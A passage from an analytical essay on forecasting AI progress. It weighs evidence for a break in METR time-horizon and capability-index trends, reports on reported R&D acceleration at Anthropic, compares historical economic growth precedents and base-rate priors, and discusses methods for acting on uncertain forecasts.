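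Both projections fell inside METR's range until November 2025, when the old trend's projection dropped just below it. Checking the models one at a time somewhat understates the evidence for a break. All the models attempted the same tasks, so some of the error affects them equally and cancels out when they are compared. Three estimates in a row above the old trend were therefore better evidence than any one of them, but the evidence for a break was still only suggestive in early 2025.

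A forecaster also had good reasons to expect the old pace to return. Reasoning models might have caused a one-time jump, after which progress would continue at its former rate. Companies had been spending little on the new kind of training, so they could increase that spending very quickly at first but not indefinitely. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis that accepts the faster trend, still gives a slowdown in 2026–27 as its best guess, but allows that progress could speed up instead.

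The sensible forecast in early 2025 was therefore a wide range that covered both trends, and its centre could reasonably have been about halfway between them. On the capabilities index, starting from o1's score of 142.3 in December 2024, the old pace led to about 150 by the following November and the new pace to 156.5. The midpoint of 153 would have been close to the actual record of 154. On time horizons, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the midpoint for November was a little over three hours, which would have been too low, as the outcome was nearly five. The range would have covered both results, whereas a forecaster who extended the old slope would have fallen further behind every month.

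Some well-informed people were still undecided a year later. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls seeing "ambiguity" in January 2026 about whether the recent doubling time was really shorter. Cotra's median forecast was a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, only slightly above the old trend. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was wide because the model could already do most of METR's tasks, so by the time the break was clear, the test was becoming too easy to measure the new trend precisely.

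### Whether the tests created the break

The agreement between the index and the time horizon may reflect a shared flaw. Both measures combine easier, older tests with harder, newer ones, and the newer ones contain more problems that take many steps. Scores on such problems exaggerate small improvements. If a model's reliability at each step rises from 90% to 95%, its score on one-step tasks rises by 5 points, but its score on ten-step tasks rises from 35% to 60%. If the tests became more sensitive in this way just as reasoning models arrived, steady progress could look like an acceleration on both measures.

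The index's formula is supposed to correct for this, since each benchmark has its own slope. But the correction assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, which is unlikely to be exactly true. METR fits one curve per model to short and long tasks together, so it can't fully separate a change in the model from a change in the type of task. WeirdML, a single benchmark, showed no acceleration, which fits this objection as well as it fits Epoch's explanation about training.

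Other evidence suggests that METR's chart may instead understate the acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models were in the easier range from 2023 until about October 2024, and their time horizons then grew faster in the harder range.

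Errors in the human completion times don't seem to explain the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the time horizons. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and the doubling time could be wrong.

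These checks make it unlikely that the whole acceleration is an artefact, but they leave its size uncertain. It is also narrower than "capability" implies. Epoch notes that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes it easy to train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

In a November 2026 update, METR added more open-ended tasks, including designing tests of AI and judging philosophical arguments (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models judged the arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results show that models were weaker at judgment than at coding,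 but determining whether their judgment was improving more slowly would require results from the same tasks over several years.

### A possible second acceleration

Progress on tasks with checkable answers remained exponential through 2026, and at Anthropic it may have sped up again. METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

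Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for about 80% of the current speedup, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

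Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". It said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The redacted material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the speedup, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.)

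Cotra also estimates how much more productive AI would have to make researchers to double the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from better software and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done. Cotra puts the current figure nearer ten, because the easiest improvements are already gone. Anthropic staff informally reported a twelvefold boost, which is close, but people's impressions of their own productivity are weak evidence.

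The public data also fit a less dramatic explanation, that each company sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the 2024 break occurred at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's own break came only in late 2025. On this view, AI's help with research need not have caused Anthropic's acceleration, since AI agents were not good enough to have caused OpenAI's.

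Epoch AI's published scores support the claim about 2024. OpenAI's best models gained about 4.5 points a year from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4o in May 2024, and then 17.5 points a year up to GPT-5. Anthropic's gained about 11.6 points a year between Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus, and 12.5 a year from then until September 2025, so they hardly sped up. The older models' scores are very uncertain, and different starting points would change these rates. But the comparison suggests that the industry's trend can steepen simply because a faster-improving company takes the lead.

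It is also unclear whether Anthropic's change was a one-time jump or a change in the growth rate, as it was with reasoning models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that the data fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one can argue from the public models alone that there was only a jump, but the unreleased models make that hard to maintain.

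Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that, according to Cotra, the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while the company has said that it "may imminently" do so. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

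The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic was catching up with a method that OpenAI had adopted earlier, its progress should settle at the new, faster rate. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the rate should keep rising. Another six months of scores may not be enough to tell which is right, because the two forecasts would differ by only about a point on the index.

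## Arguing from past breaks to a transformative AI transition

Nobody has lived through a transformative AI transition, so every forecast of one relies on a comparison with some other kind of event, and the choice of event largely determines the forecast. If AI progress settles at its new, faster rate, forecasters can use electricity or the internet to predict the economic effects. The industrial revolution, when economic growth itself accelerated, may be a better comparison if AI does more and more of the research and progress keeps speeding up.

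### What different precedents predict

Economists have good records of recessions, but recessions are probably a poor guide to the whole AI transition. Most economies return to growth within a year or two, so a forecaster who relied on recessions would expect AI to cause a few bad years and then a return to normal. Part of the transition could go that way, for example if companies spent too much on data centres and a slump followed, but the slump would not make AI systems less capable. The pandemic's economic effects faded quickly because governments could let businesses reopen, and there is no similar reason to expect AI to go away.

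Earlier technologies are a closer match to AI, since people rarely give up a useful technology. They also spread slowly. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and about half in 1920. Factory owners first had to replace buildings designed around a central steam engine. American output per person kept growing by about 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers.

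The growth rate of the world economy has risen by a very large factor only twice, with the spread of farming and with the industrial revolution. These are the closest precedents for what people mean by transformative AI, but two is a very small sample.

The table shows what each kind of precedent would mean for an economy over ten years. The growth rates come from the studies discussed below.

| Reference class | Growth it suggests | Output after ten years, as a multiple of today's |
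|---|---|---|
| Recessions | 2% a year, after a dip | 1.2 |
| Earlier technologies | 2.5% to 3.5% a year | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Farming and industry, slowest estimate | Doubling every four years | 5.7 |
| Ten thousand years of accelerating growth | 30% a year | 14 |

### Past changes in world economic growth

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to past estimates of world population and extended it. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. About 8 billion people were alive that day, because families began having fewer children soon after the forecast appeared.

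*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes history as a few long periods of steady growth. In Hanson's preferred model, world output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. Growth became roughly 140 to 250 times as fast with each transition. Another transition of that size would make output double about every two weeks. A second model fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% rather than 1.7%, but gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years.

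A forecaster in 1700 could have tried the same reasoning with the one earlier change, from hunting to farming. On Hanson's figures, growth had become 246 times as fast, which would imply a next doubling time of 3.7 years, fairly close to the actual 6.3 years. But if the forecaster had assumed that farming would last for as many doublings as hunting had, they would have predicted the next change for around the year 3200.

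Hanson's preferred model has not predicted later growth well. In the model, industry overtakes the older kind of growth in 2020, when the equation implies that world output should be growing by 5% to 6% a year. Actual growth in the 2010s was roughly 3% to 4%.

The data from before 1500 may be too poor to show a long history of rising growth rates. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that a widely used set of population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seems to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He found that a single acceleration around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long series of increases. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, where the data are better, and that a model with several separate periods needs more parameters to fit the same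 history.

In another reply to Garfinkel, the economist David Roodman thought it plausible that growth speeds up in episodes and that all of them are behind us. But he also pointed out that rejecting smooth acceleration doesn't rule out an explosion in growth, because Hanson's model has separate episodes and still predicts an enormous jump.

A theory of why growth changed would be more useful than another curve fitted to past growth. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) describes a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose. This broke the loop, and growth in the leading economies then stayed roughly constant. If AI systems could replace researchers and workers, higher output would pay for more AI systems,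 which would produce more ideas and restore the loop.

Davidson concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. The theory explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth since, which neither trend does by itself. It also identifies AI's ability to replace people in research and production as the thing to watch, but it doesn't predict when that will happen.

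### A prior from years of failure

One way to estimate the timing is to count how long people have tried without success. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, starts with the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events with an unknown but constant chance. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a chance of 1/(*n* + 2). The chance of at least one success in the next *k* attempts is

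*k*/(*n* + *k* + 1).

The field of AI research dates from 1956, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. The rule gives a 16/81 chance, or 20%, of AGI in the 16 years to 2036. By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 years without AGI, with ten remaining, so the chance falls to 10/81, or 12%.

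The estimated chance depends heavily on when the count begins. Starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable, gives 26 failures and a chance of 27%. The chance falls to 2.6% if the count starts in 1650, when philosophers were first trying to represent reasoning with symbols.

Laplace's rule also gives the first attempt a 50% chance. Applied to AI, it would have given researchers in 1956 a 91% chance of building AGI within ten years. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a lower figure, 1/*N*, taken from a reference class. The chance for the next *k* years becomes

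*k*/(*N* + *n* + *k* − 1).

The table applies this formula to the ten years from 2027 to 2036.

| Source of the first-year chance | First-year chance | Count from 1956 | Count from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/2 | 12% | 27% |
| Ambitious technologies that scientists set out to build, optimistic | 1/50 | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| Technologies that transformed work, upper limit | 1/130 | 4.8% | 6.1% |
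| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| Ambitious technologies, conservative | 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Ambitious technologies, lower limit | 1/3,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Davidson considered ambitious technologies the most relevant class and mathematical conjectures the least relevant, although the conjectures had the best data. The rate drawn from the conjectures is now out of date because of AI's recent results in mathematics.

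Besides counting each year as an attempt, Davidson tried counting each percentage increase in the number of researcher-years or in the computing power used to train the largest systems. Computing power was growing so fast that many attempts fell in the next few years, which raised the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 15%. Davidson's overall estimate in 2021, averaged over many such choices, was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

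A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that research isn't a series of repeated attempts and calls the method "useless". Davidson argues in its defence that the result depends more on the inputs than on the assumption of repeated attempts. After the first few decades, a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order gave probabilities within a factor of two of those from the repeated-attempts model.

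A more serious problem is that the method ignores how good AI has become. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the estimated chance of AGI in the next year was one in 364 at the end of 2020, and six more years without AGI lower it to one in 370, despite the enormous progress made in that time. Davidson intended the result as a starting point for people to revise with other evidence, and that evidence should now count for far more than the starting point.

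### Economists and the case for base rates

Economists who forecast AI's effects mostly stay close to historical growth rates. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the American public. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030, but annual economic growth of only 2.5%. Government agencies and private forecasters typically predicted 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

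In a "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Even then, economists expected growth of just 3.5% by 2050. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55%. The experts as a whole attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

Other estimates that Karger and colleagues review are much further apart. At the low end, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The OECD estimates a gain of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in countries with high exposure to AI. Anton Korinek models an economy after AGI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse. Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

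Economists have a good reason to start from base rates. Every major technology of the past 150 years had supporters who expected it to change everything, yet average growth in the leading economy barely moved. A forecast of lasting acceleration would have been wrong each time. Economists in the survey also cited slow adoption, an ageing population and infrastructure shortages.

The base rate assumes that AI, like those technologies, will leave other work for the people it displaces. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories and offices, where machines could not yet replace them. The historical record has no case of a technology that could also do most of the jobs people moved to, as AI could in the rapid scenario.

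The tasks that AI can't do could still slow growth a great deal. Suppose AI does 90% of all work at almost no cost, but every product still needs the other 10% from people. If everyone moved to that remaining work, output could rise tenfold, then stop rising until AI could do more of the work. A tenfold rise is 8% annual growth over 30 years, or 26% over ten. Growth before output reached that limit could therefore still be far faster than the economists expect.

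Even the productivity trend without AI is open to dispute. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by constant amounts, not constant percentages. If productivity is 100 and rises by two points a year, it reaches 200 after 50 years, compared with 269 if it grows by 2% a year. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that this pattern also matches professional forecasts better than constant percentage growth does. A forecaster who extended this pattern would expect percentage growth to keep falling without AI. But Philippon also finds that the size of the yearly gain changed in the distant past, so this trend has structural breaks too.

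### The case for extending AI trends

Trend extrapolators start from measurements of AI instead of comparisons with other technologies. Their best argument is their recent record. Forecasters who expected AI progress to slow have mostly been wrong, and no individual in the 2022 tournament reliably beat trend extrapolation. Todd argued in March 2025 that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. The four are larger initial training runs, reinforcement learning, more computing time per answer, and software that lets models act as agents.

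Todd at first forecast values between the old trend and the faster one, and reports making more accurate forecasts after correcting this at the end of 2025. Forecasts can also err in the opposite direction, and Todd's median forecast of $225 billion a year for leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Forecasters who extrapolate must also choose whether to extend the current rate of progress or its acceleration. According to Cotra, if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

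Benchmark results also may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with data from inside AI companies. The extrapolated task length at 80% success was 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if real-world task lengths also doubled every four months, they would reach the extrapolated level only about 20 months late. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026, so the delay was getting longer. The comparison covers only four months and involves different kinds of tasks, but it suggests that forecasters should measure the trend in real work separately instead of assuming it matches the benchmarks.

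### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society about as slowly as earlier technologies did. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. In World Bank slides of the same title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

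They divide technological change into three stages. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with law firms: a company invents a better language model, another turns it into a legal research tool, and law firms then have to adopt the tool. A faster first stage does little to speed up the last one, because law firms still have to check the tool's work, train staff and decide who is liable for mistakes.

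An expert quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* similarly said that "radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years." This view explains why forecasters could badly underestimate benchmark scores and still be right, so far, that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment.

AI research may be an exception to slow diffusion, because an AI company can start using a new model in its own research within days, without waiting for customers or regulators. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems repeatedly improving themselves. Even then, he argues, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

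Evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic therefore bears on the exception, but it doesn't refute the general argument, because hospitals and courts could still take years to change. A more capable AI system might help them adapt faster, such as by writing software to connect itself to their old records, but it couldn't by itself change the law on who may sign a prescription.

### Whether to use probabilities at all

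The economists John Kay and Mervyn King think it is a mistake to put a probability on an event like this. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), they distinguish problems with known possible outcomes, such as a card game, from situations where people can't list what might happen. Before anyone had thought of the wheel, nobody could have estimated the chance of its invention, because describing the wheel would have meant inventing it. They advise decision makers to ask what is going on, build the best explanation they can, and choose plans that will still work if that explanation is wrong.

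In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere argues that people can revise probabilities sensibly only if the true explanation is among those they are considering. Sempere suspects that this condition often fails for AI, and notes that observers, including researchers who had worried about AI for years, didn't foresee the rise of large language models. A forecaster in 2010 could have given careful probabilities to several routes to advanced AI and still omitted the one that companies took.

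This objection is strongest for questions about what society will look like after transformative AI, because the important possibilities may not have names yet. It is weaker for narrower questions, such as whether AI will complete a specific task by 2028. Tetlock's experts did better than simple rules on 25-year questions about nuclear weapons, so long horizons don't always make probabilities worthless.

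As with the warnings about the Large Hadron Collider, people who refuse to give a probability still make a judgment about the risk when they decide whether to act. If a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $20 billion, a government that declines to buy it is acting as though the chance of the loss is below 5%. Kay and King could reply that the size of the loss is as uncertain as its probability, which is true for transformative AI.

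### Capability forecasts and political forecasts

People who forecast AI progress well may be no better than others at forecasting how society will respond. Nardo argued this in December 2026, mainly from two scenarios that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote. The first, from 2021, did well on AI capabilities, but it also predicted a surge in AI propaganda, an internet divided along ideological lines, and AI systems that shifted people's political views. The second, *AI 2027*, had China centralizing its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

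Nardo lists five successes for the 2021 scenario, described as mostly technical, and four failures, described as mostly political or cultural. But three of the successes are partly about business or culture: AI revenue high enough to pay for large training runs, the widespread use of AI assistants by 2026, and companies shaping what chatbots say about their feelings. Counting these three as non-technical gives two successes out of two on technical questions and three out of seven on the others. The technical forecasts still did better, as Nardo describes, but the pattern is much weaker.

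In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, the newsletter AGI Friday also credits *AI 2027* with anticipating something like the US government blocking the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable model.

All the failed predictions were also of large changes within a few years, and a no-change forecast would have been right each time. On AI capabilities, a no-change forecast would have been badly wrong. Someone who always expected dramatic change would therefore have looked skilled on capabilities and unskilled on politics without knowing much about either. Similarly, the experts in the 2022 tournament were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

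Other evidence supports the broader claim that forecasts of AI's capabilities don't determine forecasts of its social effects. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, point out that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened, while AI companies took most observers by surprise. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they had different views of what capable AI would do to the economy, not how fast AI would improve, so even a perfect forecast of capabilities would have left most of the disagreement unresolved.

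To test Nardo's claim properly, researchers would need to ask the same people for probabilities on matched technical and political questions, then compare both sets of forecasts with those from simple rules. Until someone does this, the claim is plausible but rests on very few cases, most from one forecaster. Organizations could still act on it cheaply by asking AI specialists what systems will be able to do, and people with a good record of forecasting politics how governments would respond to each possibility.

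### When forecasts go out of date

AI may also change faster than people can collect and publish forecasts. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow about 13-fold (2^3.75) in 15 months, so respondents to a 15-month-old survey would have seen systems with only about one-thirteenth of the current time horizon. The growth would be about 10-fold with a doubling time of 135 days and about 4.5-fold with 210 days.

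Readers often rely on old survey answers. Someone who consulted the December 2024 survey of AI researchers in March 2026 would have been using answers about 15 months old. Surveys can also go out of date while they are still open, as the Forecasting Research Institute's questions about time horizons did in spring 2026.

A forecast goes out of date more slowly than a description because a forecaster can allow for growth. If the survey respondents had expected capability to double every seven months, their forecast for 15 months later would be too low by a factor of three rather than 13, because the error would come only from the change in the trend, not from all the progress since the survey.

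Governments face the same delay. If a law takes two years to draft and pass, task length would double six times before the law came into force, and systems could then handle tasks 64 times as long. A 13-fold or 64-fold increase in task length doesn't imply an equally large increase in economic effect, but a law with a fixed capability threshold could easily be out of date when it comes into force.

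### Forecasts that change the outcome

A warning about AI can lead people to prevent what it describes. Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident is 40% if a government does nothing and 5% if it acts, and the government will act only if forecasters put the chance at 20% or more. Then no published forecast can be correct, because any forecast of 20% or more lowers the true chance to 5%, and any forecast below 20% leaves it at 40%.

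Forecasters can avoid this by giving a conditional forecast for each choice the government might make. But Sempere notes that once people take preventive measures, nobody can score the forecast of what would have happened without them.

Warnings can also backfire. Sempere quotes a 2023 post in which Sam Altman said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, had done more to accelerate AGI "than anyone else". Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and helping DeepMind get funding. Forecasts of rapid progress can likewise attract the investment that makes them come true.

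The AI Futures Project forecast in November 2026 that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress by much (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Stating the condition makes the forecast clearer, but predicting what will actually happen also requires estimating the chance of a deliberate slowdown, which is a political question.

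### What to do with unreliable forecasts

Frequent updating is the best supported of the usual remedies. Social scientists forecast the first pandemic winter more accurately with six more months of data, and statistical methods that restart from recent figures recover sooner after a location shift. But forecasters who update often may react too strongly to one report. Before METR published its findings about Anthropic, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would surpass the best human researchers before 2029, and was the most bullish of the AI Futures Project's forecasters. Afterwards, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027. That is a large revision after one company's evidence, much of it redacted, though waiting for public confirmation could take many months.

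Pooling forecasts also has strong support, but mainly when their errors differ. Taking the median of COVID-19 forecasts protected users from the worst models, while averaging IMF and private growth forecasts would have achieved almost nothing. More elaborate pooling may not add much. AGI Friday describes research on American football, baseball and film revenues in which prediction markets did only slightly better than polls or very simple statistical models. For AI, a pool that includes trend extrapolations, base rates and adoption data should protect better against a break than a large panel whose members all rely on the same precedent.

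Leading indicators worked when forecasters understood the delay between a signal and its result, as with COVID-19 cases and deaths. Possible indicators for AI include the length of tasks that companies hand over to it in practice and the share of research it does without help. Sempere recommends combining several such measures into an index, since no single question captures what people mean by AGI. Nobody yet knows how long before wider economic change these indicators would move, so the case for using them rests on an untested analogy with cases like COVID-19.

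The evidence for scenario planning is weaker. Shell's managers responded quickly to the 1973 oil embargo after working through a similar scenario, but successes like this are easier to remember than scenarios that didn't help. Sempere warns that scenario planning may rely even more than forecasting does on the assumption that planners know broadly what is coming. Scenarios seem most useful for identifying decisions that would be hard to reverse, and least useful for judging what is likely.

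The last approach is to choose plans that work reasonably well under several forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience for this reason, and 72% of the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey supported retraining for workers affected by AI. A 2024 study they cite found that an American programme for workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade shortened unemployment by an average of 1.26 quarters and raised total earnings by more than $18,000. Such a programme could be worth having even if AI changes the economy slowly, but there might be few jobs to retrain people for if AI could do most of them.

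The argument for such plans rests more on decision theory than on forecasting records. Suppose one plan costs $1 billion if AI changes the economy slowly and $20 billion if it does so quickly, while another costs $4 billion either way. The second plan is cheaper on average if the chance of rapid change is above about 16%. Officials who put that chance between 20% and 60% can choose the second plan without agreeing on which past break AI most resembles.
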